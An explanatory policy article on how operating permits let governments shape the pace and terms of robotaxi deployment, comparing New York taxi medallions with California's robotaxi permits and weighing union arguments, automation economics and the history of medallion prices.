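# Operating permits as a way for governments to control the pace and terms of AI deployment: taxis, ride-hailing and robotaxis

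## What an operating permit is and how it differs from rules on vehicles and AI models

An operating permit, also called an operator licence, is a government's permission for a firm or a person to run a service. Taxi owners need one in most North American cities, and so do companies that run robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. The government that issues the permit can usually refuse it, limit how many it hands out, attach conditions and take it back. *Regulation of the North American Taxicab Industry* (Seymour, 2018) traces the practice to London, where an 1831 act required carriage owners to get a licence before picking up passengers on the street, set a maximum fare and barred drivers from refusing anyone willing to pay it. North American cities began regulating taxis similarly in the 1920s and 1930s.

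Robotaxis have given operating permits, a long-standing instrument, a new use. By November 2025, Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had completed 17 million rides, according to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026). In the United States, Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, among other cities. A government that decides who may run such a service has, at least on paper, some control over when software replaces paid drivers and under what conditions. How much control it has in practice is disputed.

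### A taxi ride in New York

A driver licence permits an individual to drive. In New York City, a taxi driver needs a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission as well as an ordinary state licence.

The car itself is subject to vehicle approval, a rule on the product that specifies the requirements a vehicle must meet to be sold or used, whoever operates it. In the United States, the federal government sets the safety standards and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. The standards are the same for a taxi as for a family car.

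Taxis in New York City need an operating permit. Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Transportation of Passengers for Hire by Motor Vehicles*, a cab may operate in the city only while its owner holds a current vehicle licence from the taxi commission. For a yellow cab, the permit takes the form of a medallion, which the city issues in limited numbers and the owner can use, lease or sell. (Strictly, the medallion is the metal plate on the outside of the car that displays the licence number.) NYC Business' *Medallion Owner, Individual* explains that only medallion taxis may pick up people who hail them on the street anywhere in the city.

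The permit and the driver licence often belong to different people. A yellow cab owner may lease a medallion instead of buying one, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Get a Yellow Cab License*, and Seymour notes that in many cities medallions cost so much that investors own them and rent them out to drivers. A rule that protects permit holders may therefore do little for drivers.

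A fourth kind of permission, the model rule, places duties on the developer of an AI model, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. Model rules do not apply to this ride because no software is driving the cab.

### A robotaxi ride in San Francisco

The second passenger books a Waymo through an app and gets into a car with an empty driver's seat. The car is still subject to vehicle approval. California's rules on commercial service, the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles meet the federal standards or to show an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. The same requirement covers cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

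In California, the operating permit comes in two parts. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the manufacturer a deployment permit, which allows its vehicles onto public roads for commercial use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then issues a permit to carry paying passengers. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company applying for this second permit must already hold the DMV permit and, for driverless service, must submit a plan for protecting passengers.

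The DMV's permit is something of a hybrid, because part of the application concerns the machine. The manufacturer has to describe a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough, and the safety case must cover "artificial intelligence safety". Of all the requirements on the ride, this is the closest to a model rule. But a model rule applies to the developer wherever people use the software, while the safety case affects only whether this manufacturer may run these cars on the California roads and during the hours it has named. The DMV's permit therefore belongs with operating permits, even though engineers write much of the paperwork.

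No one in a driverless robotaxi acts as its licensed driver. Some licensing requirements remain in the rules on remote operators, the people who assist or direct automated vehicles from elsewhere. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists licensing qualifications for them among the changes the state adopted in April 2026.

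### Why the operating permit matters more once the driver is gone

In the New York ride, the city can control the service through both the driver and the cab. Automation removes the driver. The robotaxi ride is still subject to a federal vehicle standard that is the same in every state, perhaps a rule on AI models that applies to the developer, and the operating permit. Of these, only the permit lets a government decide where a service may run and with how many cars, so it becomes the main way a local government could allow or refuse the service.

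An operating permit also becomes a blunter and more powerful tool when it covers a robotaxi fleet, because a state that restricts it changes how the whole fleet operates at once, while a taxi commission that suspends a driver licence stops one person from driving. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after several had driven into an active construction closure. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that service on surface streets continued as normal and that the ban would last until the company showed it had corrected the fault.

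Whether a local government can issue operating permits depends on the place and the type of service. Cities usually regulate taxis in North America. For robotaxis, Deng and He describe rules that vary by country. American states regulate testing, deployment and commercial passenger service. China uses city-level permits, and in 2025 Shenzhen granted Pony.ai a citywide permit for fully driverless commercial service. The United Kingdom set up a national authorisation scheme in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and Germany amended its national road traffic law in 2021 to allow autonomous vehicles in specified operating areas. Rules on AI models, where they exist, come from state and national governments.

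California's cities have very little of the power that New York has over its cabs. A manufacturer must certify that it has notified local authorities in writing of the roads, hours and starting date, but those authorities have no vote on its application. Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, but only temporarily and in response to a public safety problem. In September 2026 the San Diego City Council unanimously asked state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Local transport officials renewed the call after the freeway ban, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

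### What a permit can do

New York's taxi rules and California's robotaxi rules give regulators much the same powers, although they come from different levels of government and different centuries. The New York City Charter (American Legal Publishing's text) lists the taxi commission's powers. California's first permit for driverless passenger service, issued to the developer Cruise in June 2022, is a good example of a robotaxi permit with narrow terms. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) described the permit in detail when it announced the decision.

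| Power | New York taxis | California robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry | No cab may run without a licence from the taxi commission | The DMV may refuse a firm that breaks its rules or poses an unreasonable safety risk |
| Cap numbers | The city can add medallions only by passing a local law | Cruise's first permit covered 30 cars; the DMV can order a fleet reduction |
| Limit area and hours | Some licensed vehicles may take street hails only in specified parts of the city | Cruise could use select streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog |
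| Set fares and fees | The commission sets fares after a public hearing; a cab licence costs $550 a year | Companies may not charge for rides in test vehicles; each DMV application costs $3,275 |
| Attach conditions | Inspection every four months, insurance | A passenger safety plan; staff who answer emergency services within 30 seconds |
| Demand data | The commission can inspect accounts and require reports | Miles driven, collisions, hard braking, stranded vehicles |
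| Suspend or withdraw | The commission revokes the licence of a cab that stands idle for 60 days, with some exceptions | The DMV can suspend after 30 days' notice, or at once if it finds an imminent hazard |

A cap here is a legal limit on the number of permits or operating vehicles. The two systems differ most in how they use caps. New York fixes the total for the whole market, while California has limited the fleets of individual companies for safety reasons.

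Even a permit system with every power in the table is of no use for a purpose that the legislature never gave it. Under California's rules, the DMV must approve a complete application once it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The rules give officials no ground for holding back robotaxis to protect drivers' jobs. The utilities commission has wider aims, including lower emissions and better transport for people with disabilities and people in low-income communities, but drivers' jobs are not among the four goals it has adopted for its robotaxi programmes.

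### Pace and terms

People who want to use permits to manage automation tend to conflate control over pace with control over terms. Pace covers when a service may start and how many vehicles it may run, while terms cover what the operator owes workers, riders and the city. The 30-car limit in Cruise's permit controlled pace and gave taxi drivers nothing. A rule that every robotaxi company must share its trip data controls terms, and a company could comply with it at any fleet size.

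Taxi regulators have long controlled both entry to the trade and the terms of operation. Seymour mentions that some early North American rules restricted entry and set maximum working days and minimum wages for drivers. New York's taxi commission may still take drivers' income into account when it sets fares.

The two can also overlap. In Minneapolis, some council members recently wanted to require a safety monitor, a person ready to take over the driving, in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi. They cited safety and possible job losses among Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The draft would have entitled monitors to at least a minimum wage, as reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. This is formally a condition of service, but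 saving on labour is one of the main commercial reasons to run robotaxis, and a company that has to pay someone to sit in each car loses much of that saving. A strict enough condition can therefore keep a service out of a city as effectively as a refusal. St. Paul took a milder course, with a council resolution that would have the planning commission study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026).

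Control over pace may also give a government bargaining power over terms, because a company that wants a larger fleet has a reason to accept conditions it would otherwise resist. Whether governments have actually struck such bargains, and whether workers gained from them, are empirical questions.

### Four positions and a test

Disagreement about operating permits falls roughly into four positions:

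- Governments should use permits to slow automation down and to secure better terms for the people it displaces, that is, those who lose work or earnings when an automated system takes over their tasks.
- Limits on entry mainly create rent, which is income above what it takes to bring a service to market, and the rent goes to whoever owns the permits.
- Determined companies get past permits, as they did with ride-hailing, in which passengers book trips by app with drivers who use private cars.
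- National rules should deal with safety, and governments should help displaced workers directly instead of restricting the services that displace them.

These positions are partly about values, but much of the argument is about whether permits work. A permit works, in the sense of giving a government *effective control*, if it binds, serves the stated aim and survives challenge.

A permit requirement can control a market only if it covers the main companies in it. New York's medallion cap still applied to yellow cabs when Uber arrived, but Uber's cars needed no medallion and operated under lighter rules, as *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes. The cap remained law but lost most of its effect on the market.

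A permit can be fully binding and still fail to achieve its purpose. If a city caps the number of cabs to protect drivers, but the investors who own the medallions collect the benefit through higher lease payments, the cap has held without protecting drivers. Judging a permit therefore requires comparing the government's stated purpose with who gained.

Challenges come from courts, rival politicians and higher levels of government. The Minneapolis ordinance came up for a final vote on 1 October 2026, and the mayor, who could veto it, had already criticised it, as MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that morning. Pre-emption, by which a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to make rules on a subject, is harder to overcome than a veto. Wyman cites a case in which taxi owners sued Cambridge, Massachusetts, for treating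 them less favourably than ride-hailing companies. In January 2017 a federal judge dismissed the claim because the state had already pre-empted local regulation of those companies, so the city lacked the power that the taxi owners wanted it to use.

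## The case for using permits to slow and shape automation

Most of the pressure to slow automation through operating permits comes from drivers' organisations and unions, with support from some city council members and transport writers. They argue that the harm from robotaxis is local and concentrated, that a permit lets a government act before anyone loses work, that the decision can be reversed later, and that companies needing permission have a reason to bargain. Some economists have also worked out why firms may replace workers faster than is good for society. Their theory supports slowing automation under certain conditions, although they mostly study taxes rather than permits.

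### What drivers and city officials argue

New York City has roughly 100,000 taxi and for-hire drivers, according to Gothamist's *NYC cab drivers fear death of industry*. If robotaxis replace them, passengers and investors would share the gains, while the drivers and their households would bear the losses. Bhairavi Desai, executive director of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, told Gothamist that technology investors were trying "to essentially destroy a workforce". In Minneapolis, supporters of the safety monitor ordinance, which the council passed 7 to 6 before the mayor vetoed it, warned that thousands of drivers and their families could start losing income, according to Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026). Council member Robin Wonsley described the measure as protection for immigrant workers, according to Hughes's *Minneapolis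 Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (2026).

Robotaxis can also harm a city's drivers when they operate outside it. When New York's governor proposed, and then withdrew, a plan for robotaxi services in the state outside New York City, Desai argued that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city to look for it, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). This is a good argument for a statewide rule, because a city that restricts robotaxis on its own may attract displaced drivers from places that do not, who would compete with the drivers the city set out to protect.

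How much the loss of work hurts each driver also depends on the city. According to an essay in Vital City, ride-hailing is part-time, short-term work in most cities where Waymo operates, but New York is an exception. Losing a few evenings of work a week hurts a driver less than losing a full-time income.

Permits appeal to unions in large part because of their timing. Unemployment benefits and retraining usually start after people have lost work, while a permit decision comes before the first paid ride. The California Labor Federation (2023) and allied unions urged the California Public Utilities Commission to postpone a vote on driverless service until it had evidence of safety and better understood how many workers the service would displace. The commission authorised both Waymo and Cruise on 10 August 2023, according to its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). In Boston, the Teamsters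 union (2025) backed an ordinance that would commission a study, appoint an advisory board to assess it and base later rules for operators on the findings.

Ride-hailing is the usual example of the risk of regulating too late. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2025) told the CPUC that companies such as Uber and Lyft grew to vast numbers before regulators dealt with major parts of their business. The commission then had to catch up on service for disabled riders and on clean air, and in the alliance's view it never dealt with congestion. Autonomous vehicles still made up less than 1% of the American ride-hailing market in 2025, according to Rogelberg, so in most places governments can act before many drivers have lost work. They may not have long, because Waymo's fleet grew from 700 vehicles in early 2025 to about 4,000 by September 2026.

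A government that grants a permit can also suspend it. In February 2026, Teamsters leaders in California asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely, after federal regulators opened an investigation into a robotaxi that had struck a child (Teamsters 2026). The freeway ban in November showed that California's regulators are willing to restrict a fleet that is already running, at least for safety reasons. But drivers who have sold their cars and left the trade may not return after a suspension, and passengers who rely on the service will object. The power to suspend a permit is therefore most useful early on, while the fleet is small and most drivers are still working.

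American cities made this kind of bargain with street railways a century ago. They gave a railway a monopoly on rail service and in return required it to serve unprofitable districts, run day and night, maintain the street between its tracks and pay taxes. The historian Peter Norton described this arrangement on a panel transcribed in Streetsblog NYC's *A Solution, But To What Problem?* (2026), and argued that cities should apply the same principle to companies like Waymo.

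David Zipper, a journalist who writes about transport, spoke on the same panel and placed the responsibility on governments. Zipper said Waymo is "doing exactly what Waymo is designed to do", which is to grow and earn as much as it can for its investors. Zipper's advice was therefore for Congress, the federal vehicle safety regulator and New York's governor, not the company. Zipper focused more on how cities use their streets than on drivers' jobs. Even if robotaxis are safer per mile, they could lead to more crashes overall by drawing people away from public transport and adding much more driving. Inspecting individual cars would not reduce that risk. A city would need some control over the size of the fleet, which an operating permit can provide.

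Drivers' groups have proposed more specific terms. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) has asked the CPUC for a fund to compensate career drivers who lose their livelihoods to robotaxis. Three California locals of the Service Employees International Union asked the commission to consider phased deployment or fleet caps, along with programmes to help workers move to other jobs. The newsletter Changing Lanes, which is more favourable to robotaxis, predicts that they will eventually reach New York and argues that the city should ask "not whether, but on what terms". Among other terms, it proposes that robotaxi firms acquire their medallions from drivers.

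Bargaining over permits helps drivers only if the officials who issue them seek concessions for drivers, and protecting drivers' jobs is not among the CPUC's goals for robotaxis. Its proposed decision settles issues such as airport access, permit reinstatement and vehicles built without driver controls, but not the displacement of drivers. In Washington, D.C., Teamsters (2026) complained that the "guardrails" in a bill to allow driverless service did nothing for workers. A company may well make concessions to get a permit, but they may all go to passengers or the city treasury.

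### Why firms may automate too fast

The unions assume that the market would replace drivers too quickly. Economists usually want a reason to believe this, because firms normally automate to produce more at lower cost. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) found one in the finances of displaced workers.

Beraja and Zorzi model an economy in which firms can automate some occupations but not others. Automating an occupation lowers its wages. Workers can move to another occupation, but they have to wait for an opportunity, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and become permanently less productive because some of their skills do not transfer. Beraja and Zorzi set this productivity loss at 18% when they fit the model to American data.

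A displaced worker's income drops and later partly recovers. The worker often cannot borrow against the later income to pay the rent in the meantime, so money now is worth much more to them than money in a few years. The firm, however, compares present costs with future gains at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of cash. Suppose a project lowers incomes by $100 this year and raises them by $105 next year. At an interest rate of 2%, the firm goes ahead. But a driver who is behind on the rent might need $130 next year to make up for losing $100 now. If the early loss falls on such drivers, the project can do more harm than good even though it raises output.

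The market goes wrong in this way only if changing occupation is slow and borrowing is limited. If workers could move at once, their loss would be permanent, with no later recovery to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could get through the bad years by themselves. Beraja and Zorzi express the resulting difference between the two groups as an inequality:

value of a later dollar ÷ value of a dollar now (displaced workers) < value of a later dollar ÷ value of a dollar now (other workers)

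Here the value of a dollar is the extra wellbeing a person gets from spending it. The right-hand side matches the interest rate that firms use. When the left-hand side is smaller than the right, firms give too little weight to displaced workers' early losses and automate too much.

Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government in this situation should tax automation while workers are moving to other jobs and stop taxing it in the long run. Generous payments to displaced workers would be better, but Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government cannot provide enough of them. In their model, the tax is worthwhile even if the government has no wish to redistribute income.

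In their calculation for the United States, the best policy slows automation so that it takes 22 years, rather than 16, to get halfway to its long-run level. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% or 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%. To give displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements, the government would have to pay each of them $19,116 on average, or about $1.1 trillion in total.

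These gains are modest and depend heavily on the details of the model. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022), put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times the published figure. The direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The theory applies better to robotaxis than to many other uses of AI. Beraja and Zorzi name autonomous vehicles among the technologies that tend to displace low- and middle-income workers, who are more likely to spend everything they earn, whereas AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. Beraja and Zorzi treat this as a likely pattern and do not estimate taxi drivers' savings, so a city relying on the argument would need to find out how much its own drivers have saved and how easily they can borrow.

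### Adopting a technology while its harms are uncertain

The unions' request to study displacement before permitting robotaxis rests on a different idea, that it is unwise to adopt a technology widely before anyone knows what it will do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, examine when waiting is the right choice. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be seriously harmful, which they call a disaster. The harms they have in mind include disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is harmful.

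A sector should switch to the new technology when:

yearly gain from switching > chance per year of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

If a sector cannot switch back after a disaster, its loss is the value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the damage, minus what the new technology produces. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, people start with a 20% belief that the technology is harmful, a harmful technology causes its disaster after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A sector that switches at the start therefore faces a 0.5% chance per year of a disaster after which it cannot switch back (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5). For the least dangerous sectors, the loss equals 50 years' worth of output, so they should switch at the start only if the new technology produces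 at least 25% more than the old one. The required gain falls as people come to think a disaster is less likely.

The best pace of adoption is therefore slow at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60. Faster progress makes slower adoption better here because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Firms bear only part of the damage, so on their own they switch too early.

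Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a separate tax for each sector. Where that is not feasible, they propose a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the other sectors choose whether to adopt it. They prove that a well-chosen sandbox is better than no regulation. A regulator that withholds robotaxi permits until a set date does much the same thing in one sector, so this result is the closest that either model comes to a case for operating permits.

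The 40- and 60-year figures are a poor guide to robotaxis, however. They are based on an assumption that the damage is worth between one and five times the sector's output. Drivers' earnings are only part of what passengers pay, so lost earnings alone could not reach that level. When the damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman still recommend gradual adoption, but faster progress becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

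Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that society learns about the harms at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. That assumption fits job displacement poorly, because officials can forecast displacement but learn most about it by watching drivers' earnings where robotaxis operate. They acknowledge that society might learn something from early adoption in a few sectors, but leave the question to later work. The chance to learn this way is a reason for a permit authority to allow a small fleet with strict reporting duties rather than refuse permits.

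This theory is also in some tension with the claim that permits are reversible. In the model, the reason to wait is that adoption may be impossible to undo. If a city could withdraw robotaxis at any time and return to how things were, it would have much less reason to delay them. Supporters of a slow start have a stronger argument when they point to what a suspension cannot restore, such as the careers of drivers who have already left.

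### Whether a permit can do the work of a tax

Neither model supports permanently banning an automated service. Beraja and Zorzi's tax never adds more than about 7% to the cost of investing in automation, while refusing a permit is like setting an infinitely high tax. A cap that rises every year comes closer to what they recommend.

Delay also does little good unless drivers use the time to adjust, and slowing automation can give them less reason to. In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation, fewer workers change occupation during the first decade of the tax, because wages in the old occupation hold up better. Refusing robotaxis completely would remove the wage signal. If new drivers kept joining at the usual rate, as many people would be at risk when the city finally admitted robotaxis as when it first refused them. A study and an advisory board would therefore not be enough, and the delay would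 need to come with practical help such as retraining, honest advice to people thinking of becoming drivers, or the transition programmes that the Service Employees locals want.

As an alternative to the tax, Beraja and Zorzi suggest that firms that automate could pay severance to the workers they lay off. This would miss most of the drivers whom robotaxis displace, because Waymo never employed them. An operating permit has the advantage of applying to Waymo whether or not it has ever employed a driver. But a permit covers one service in one area, while the gains in Beraja and Zorzi's model come from slowing automation across occupations that employed more than half of American workers in 1980. Their 0.20% figure is therefore very weak evidence of what a single city could achieve.

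Within the area it covers, a permit is also a cruder tool than a tax. A company that pays a tax can still run robotaxis wherever they are worth the extra cost, for example late at night in districts where few drivers want to work. A permit cap limits the total number of cars and gives the company no reason to put them where drivers are scarce. Officials would have to write that into the permit conditions, and would need to know the market well to get it right. Uncertainty about future rules can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), a paper on how fast to adopt AI, cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

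Permits can also attract supporters whose main interest is not drivers' welfare, because keeping robotaxis out protects ride-hailing companies' market as well as their drivers' work. The withdrawal of New York's plan was welcome news for Uber, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026), and the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, wants a statewide ban.

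Supporters of permits can answer the comparison with taxes by pointing out that cities can issue permits but cannot tax investment in automation across the economy. The federal government can, but Beraja and Zorzi note that the American tax code currently seems to favour automation. Most of a city's drivers may be gone before Congress adopts the ideal tax. Beraja and Zorzi's model also slightly strengthens the case for permits. In it, the government returns the tax revenue to the firms, so workers benefit from the slower pace of automation and not from spending the money. A permit that slowed robotaxis by a similar amount could, in principle, help drivers in a similar way.

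This answer works only where the city controls the permit. In Philadelphia, city officials have no say over Waymo, because a 2022 Pennsylvania law gives the power to the state transport department. "The city is entirely preempted", the city transport adviser Anna Kelly told a council hearing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). California's cities are in a similar position. In such places, the state decides whether to use a permit or a tax. Nevada, for instance, already has an excise tax on transport companies that use autonomous vehicles.

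## The case that limits on entry enrich licence owners: taxi medallions

A cap on permits makes each one worth more to its owner. Supporters of slower automation hope drivers would share in that value, while many economists expect the owners to keep it. The economists' usual example is taxis, because most American cities began limiting the number of cabs in the 1930s and some let owners sell or lease their permits.

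### The economists' argument

The American economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping competitors out. A taxi owner who gains thousands of dollars a year from a cap has good reason to lobby for it, while a passenger who loses a few dollars hardly notices. The regulator may eventually serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. According to a paper from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, many economists apply this theory to taxis. In their account, cab owners obtain limits on entry in the name of good service, and the first generation of owners collects a windfall.

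Anne Krueger added in 1974 that such a windfall not only transfers money from passengers to owners but also leads people to spend money and effort on obtaining or keeping it, without providing any more service. Economists call this rent-seeking. Krueger's examples were import licences in India and Turkey, but taxi owners have also gone to court and blocked streets to defend their permits.

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that programmes designed to help an industry often leave the people in it no better off than anyone else because the gains go to those in the industry when the programme starts. When they sell, the price includes all the gains that buyers expect, so their successors earn only an ordinary return on what they paid. Ending the programme would still impose large losses on those successors, which makes it very hard to end. According to the Independent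 Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, taxi medallions were Tullock's main illustration.

### New York's cap

Anil and Ellison write in *Regulatory Distortion* (2022) that New York's taxi drivers themselves demanded the limit on entry, and that 2,000 of them took over Times Square in 1934 to protest against low wages and corruption. The number of cabs had peaked at 21,000 in 1931, and the surplus depressed earnings and clogged the streets, according to Schaller and Gilbert in *Villain or Bogeyman* (1996). The Haas Act of 1937 put a moratorium on new taxi licences. Stigler's account therefore fits the law's origins less well than its later history.

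Under the act, licences renewed automatically and owners could transfer them to anyone the city approved. City officials could issue more licences if the public needed them, but they never did, and a 1971 rewrite of the law removed that power. As the economy grew after the Second World War, licences began to trade at rising prices. Mayor Ed Koch tried to loosen the cap in the 1980s, and his successor, David Dinkins, tried later, but neither had added a single cab by the time Schaller and Gilbert wrote.

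Published counts of New York's medallions conflict. Anil and Ellison put the 1937 cap at 16,900 and the present number at 13,437. The number set by law is now 13,587, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026). For 1937, Schaller and Gilbert give 13,500 licences and Gotham Gazette's *Taxis* gives 13,566, so 16,900 is probably wrong. The total then fell to 11,787, because the city did not reissue the licences of owners who left the trade, and stayed there until the 1990s. New York now has about as many medallions as it had licensed cabs in 1937.

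### How a cap becomes an asset price

The right to run a taxi is worth nothing if anyone may enter the market, but when a cap limits the number of cabs, it is worth the extra income it brings. The United States government explained licence prices this way in *Taxi Services Regulation and Competition* (2007), a paper it submitted to the OECD.

Suppose a medallion earns its owner $40,000 a year in rent, after the costs of the car, the fuel and an ordinary wage for the driver. An investor who could earn 5% elsewhere would pay up to $800,000 for it, because $40,000 is 5% of $800,000.

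Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the cap will end and leave the medallion worthless. On average, the investor loses 10% of the price each year, and will buy only if the rent covers that loss as well as the 5% interest:

yearly rent = price × (interest rate + yearly chance the cap ends)

Dividing both sides gives the price:

price = yearly rent ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance the cap ends)

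The investor will now pay only $40,000 ÷ 0.15, or about $267,000. The medallion earns as much this year as it did before, but its price has fallen by two-thirds because buyers are less confident that the cap will last. Expected growth in the rent raises the price. If buyers think the cap is permanent and the rent will grow by 2% a year, they subtract the 2% from the interest rate, and the price becomes $40,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.33 million. Medallion prices can therefore swing widely while the number of passengers stays the same.

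A driver who borrows the full $800,000 at 5% pays $40,000 a year in interest, which uses up the entire rent. The driver keeps only an ordinary wage, and still owes the debt if the cap ends. Holcombe (2019), reviewing Tullock's argument in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, writes that such owners earn only a normal return on their asset. A driver who leases does no better, because the owner can charge up to $40,000 a year for the medallion and still find someone willing to drive for an ordinary wage. The whole gain goes to whoever owned the permit when the city imposed the cap, or to later owners who sold after buyers became more optimistic.

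Lease payments in San Francisco show how much a permit could be worth to its holder. In 2006, drivers there paid $1,900 a month to lease a permit that its holder could not sell. At 8% interest, 30 years of such payments would be worth more than $250,000, according to the OECD paper.

### What drivers kept

Schaller and Gilbert dispute part of this account, using evidence from two fare increases in New York. If owners took all the economic rent, higher lease fees should have absorbed the extra fare revenue. After the city raised fares by 22% in May 1987, take-home pay for fleet drivers, who leased cabs by the shift, rose from about $64 a shift to about $81. After a 12% fare increase in 1990, their take-home pay rose by 16%.

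Much of the explanation is a union contract that limited fleet owners to half of the extra revenue. Other owners had to compete with the fleets for drivers, so they did the same. Drivers' gains did not last. After inflation, fleet drivers' pay per shift was 5% lower in 1993 than in 1986, despite both fare increases.

Schaller and Gilbert blame leasing more than the cap. Until 1979, New York's fleet drivers received a share of each day's fares plus benefits such as paid holidays and health insurance. Then the taxi commission legalised leasing, under which a driver pays the owner a flat fee and keeps the rest. Between 1981 and 1986, what fleets kept per shift for running costs and profit rose by 72%, from $33 to $57, while total revenue rose by only 14%. Schaller and Gilbert calculate that drivers' total compensation fell by 11%, from about $76 to $67 a shift, but the 1981 items they list add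 up to only $69, which would make the fall about 3%. Drivers also worked about 15% longer.

The effects of leasing are hard to separate from those of the cap, however. In early 1987, drivers who leased by the week typically paid $375 for the medallion and $125 for the car. Owners could charge three times as much for the medallion as for the car only because the city limited the number of medallions. Leasing gave them a more efficient way to collect the economic rent that the cap created.

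Ending the cap might not have raised drivers' pay either. New York also had car services, which took booked trips and faced no limit on numbers. Their drivers took home $40 to $100 a shift, mostly towards the lower end, compared with $65 to $84 for taxi drivers who leased. Schaller and Gilbert use this comparison to defend the medallion system against critics who promised that competition would improve pay. It also fits Tullock's argument that people who do not own the permit earn roughly what they could earn elsewhere. Any advantage taxi drivers had was small compared with the price of a licence, which was $155,000 or more in the mid-1990s.

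### An experiment with leases in Boston

Leasing also puts the risk of a bad week on the driver. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021), in *Uber versus Taxi*, measured how much drivers dislike this by offering Boston Uber drivers a medallion-style lease. Uber took 20% or 25% of each fare, but drivers on the experimental lease paid a fixed sum in advance for the week and then a lower fee or none.

The experiment began in 2016 with 1,600 drivers who had averaged between 5 and 25 hours a week. The researchers first offered each driver a week without Uber's fee at no charge, and 1,031 accepted. In two later weeks, random groups of those 1,031 could buy a lease, which reduced or removed the fee for the week, for between $15 and $165. A driver who normally pays 25% earns more with a $100 fee-free lease once fares pass $400, because the fee on $400 would be $100. Drivers bought 560 leases and turned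 down 679. More than half of the refusals came from drivers who would have earned more with the lease, judging by their fares in the week of the offer. Drivers behaved as if each dollar of the lease price cost them about $1.40.

Angrist and colleagues then estimated what it would take to compensate Boston's Uber drivers for switching to a real taxi lease. The average active driver took $541 a week in fares, so a 25% fee came to about $135, and a $600 lease would cost $465 more. The driver would gain about $27 from working extra hours, because they would keep all of each fare, and so would need roughly $437 a week in compensation. Including drivers' dislike of paying in advance raises that to $677.

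These numbers overstate the burden on a career taxi driver. Many Uber drivers work part time, and someone who drives 60 hours a week can spread a $600 lease over far more fares. Hall also worked for Uber, which had an interest in the result, although the experiment randomised the offers and the other two researchers worked under a data agreement between Uber and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experiment tested a way of paying drivers, not a cap, but it shows that a lease can hurt drivers even when it would leave them with more money. Angrist and colleagues point out that a taxi commission could in principle use its revenue from leasing medallions to compensate drivers, but that drivers historically have not received the money from medallion sales.

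### The peak, the loans and the collapse

In June 2007, a New York medallion for an individual owner sold for an average of $423,000, and one for a company sold for $597,000, according to the OECD paper. By 2013, a medallion had sold for $1.26 million, according to the Manhattan Institute. It calculated that medallions had risen in value by more than 2,700% since 1975, compared with 1,675% for the Dow Jones index of American shares. Prices peaked in 2013 and 2014.

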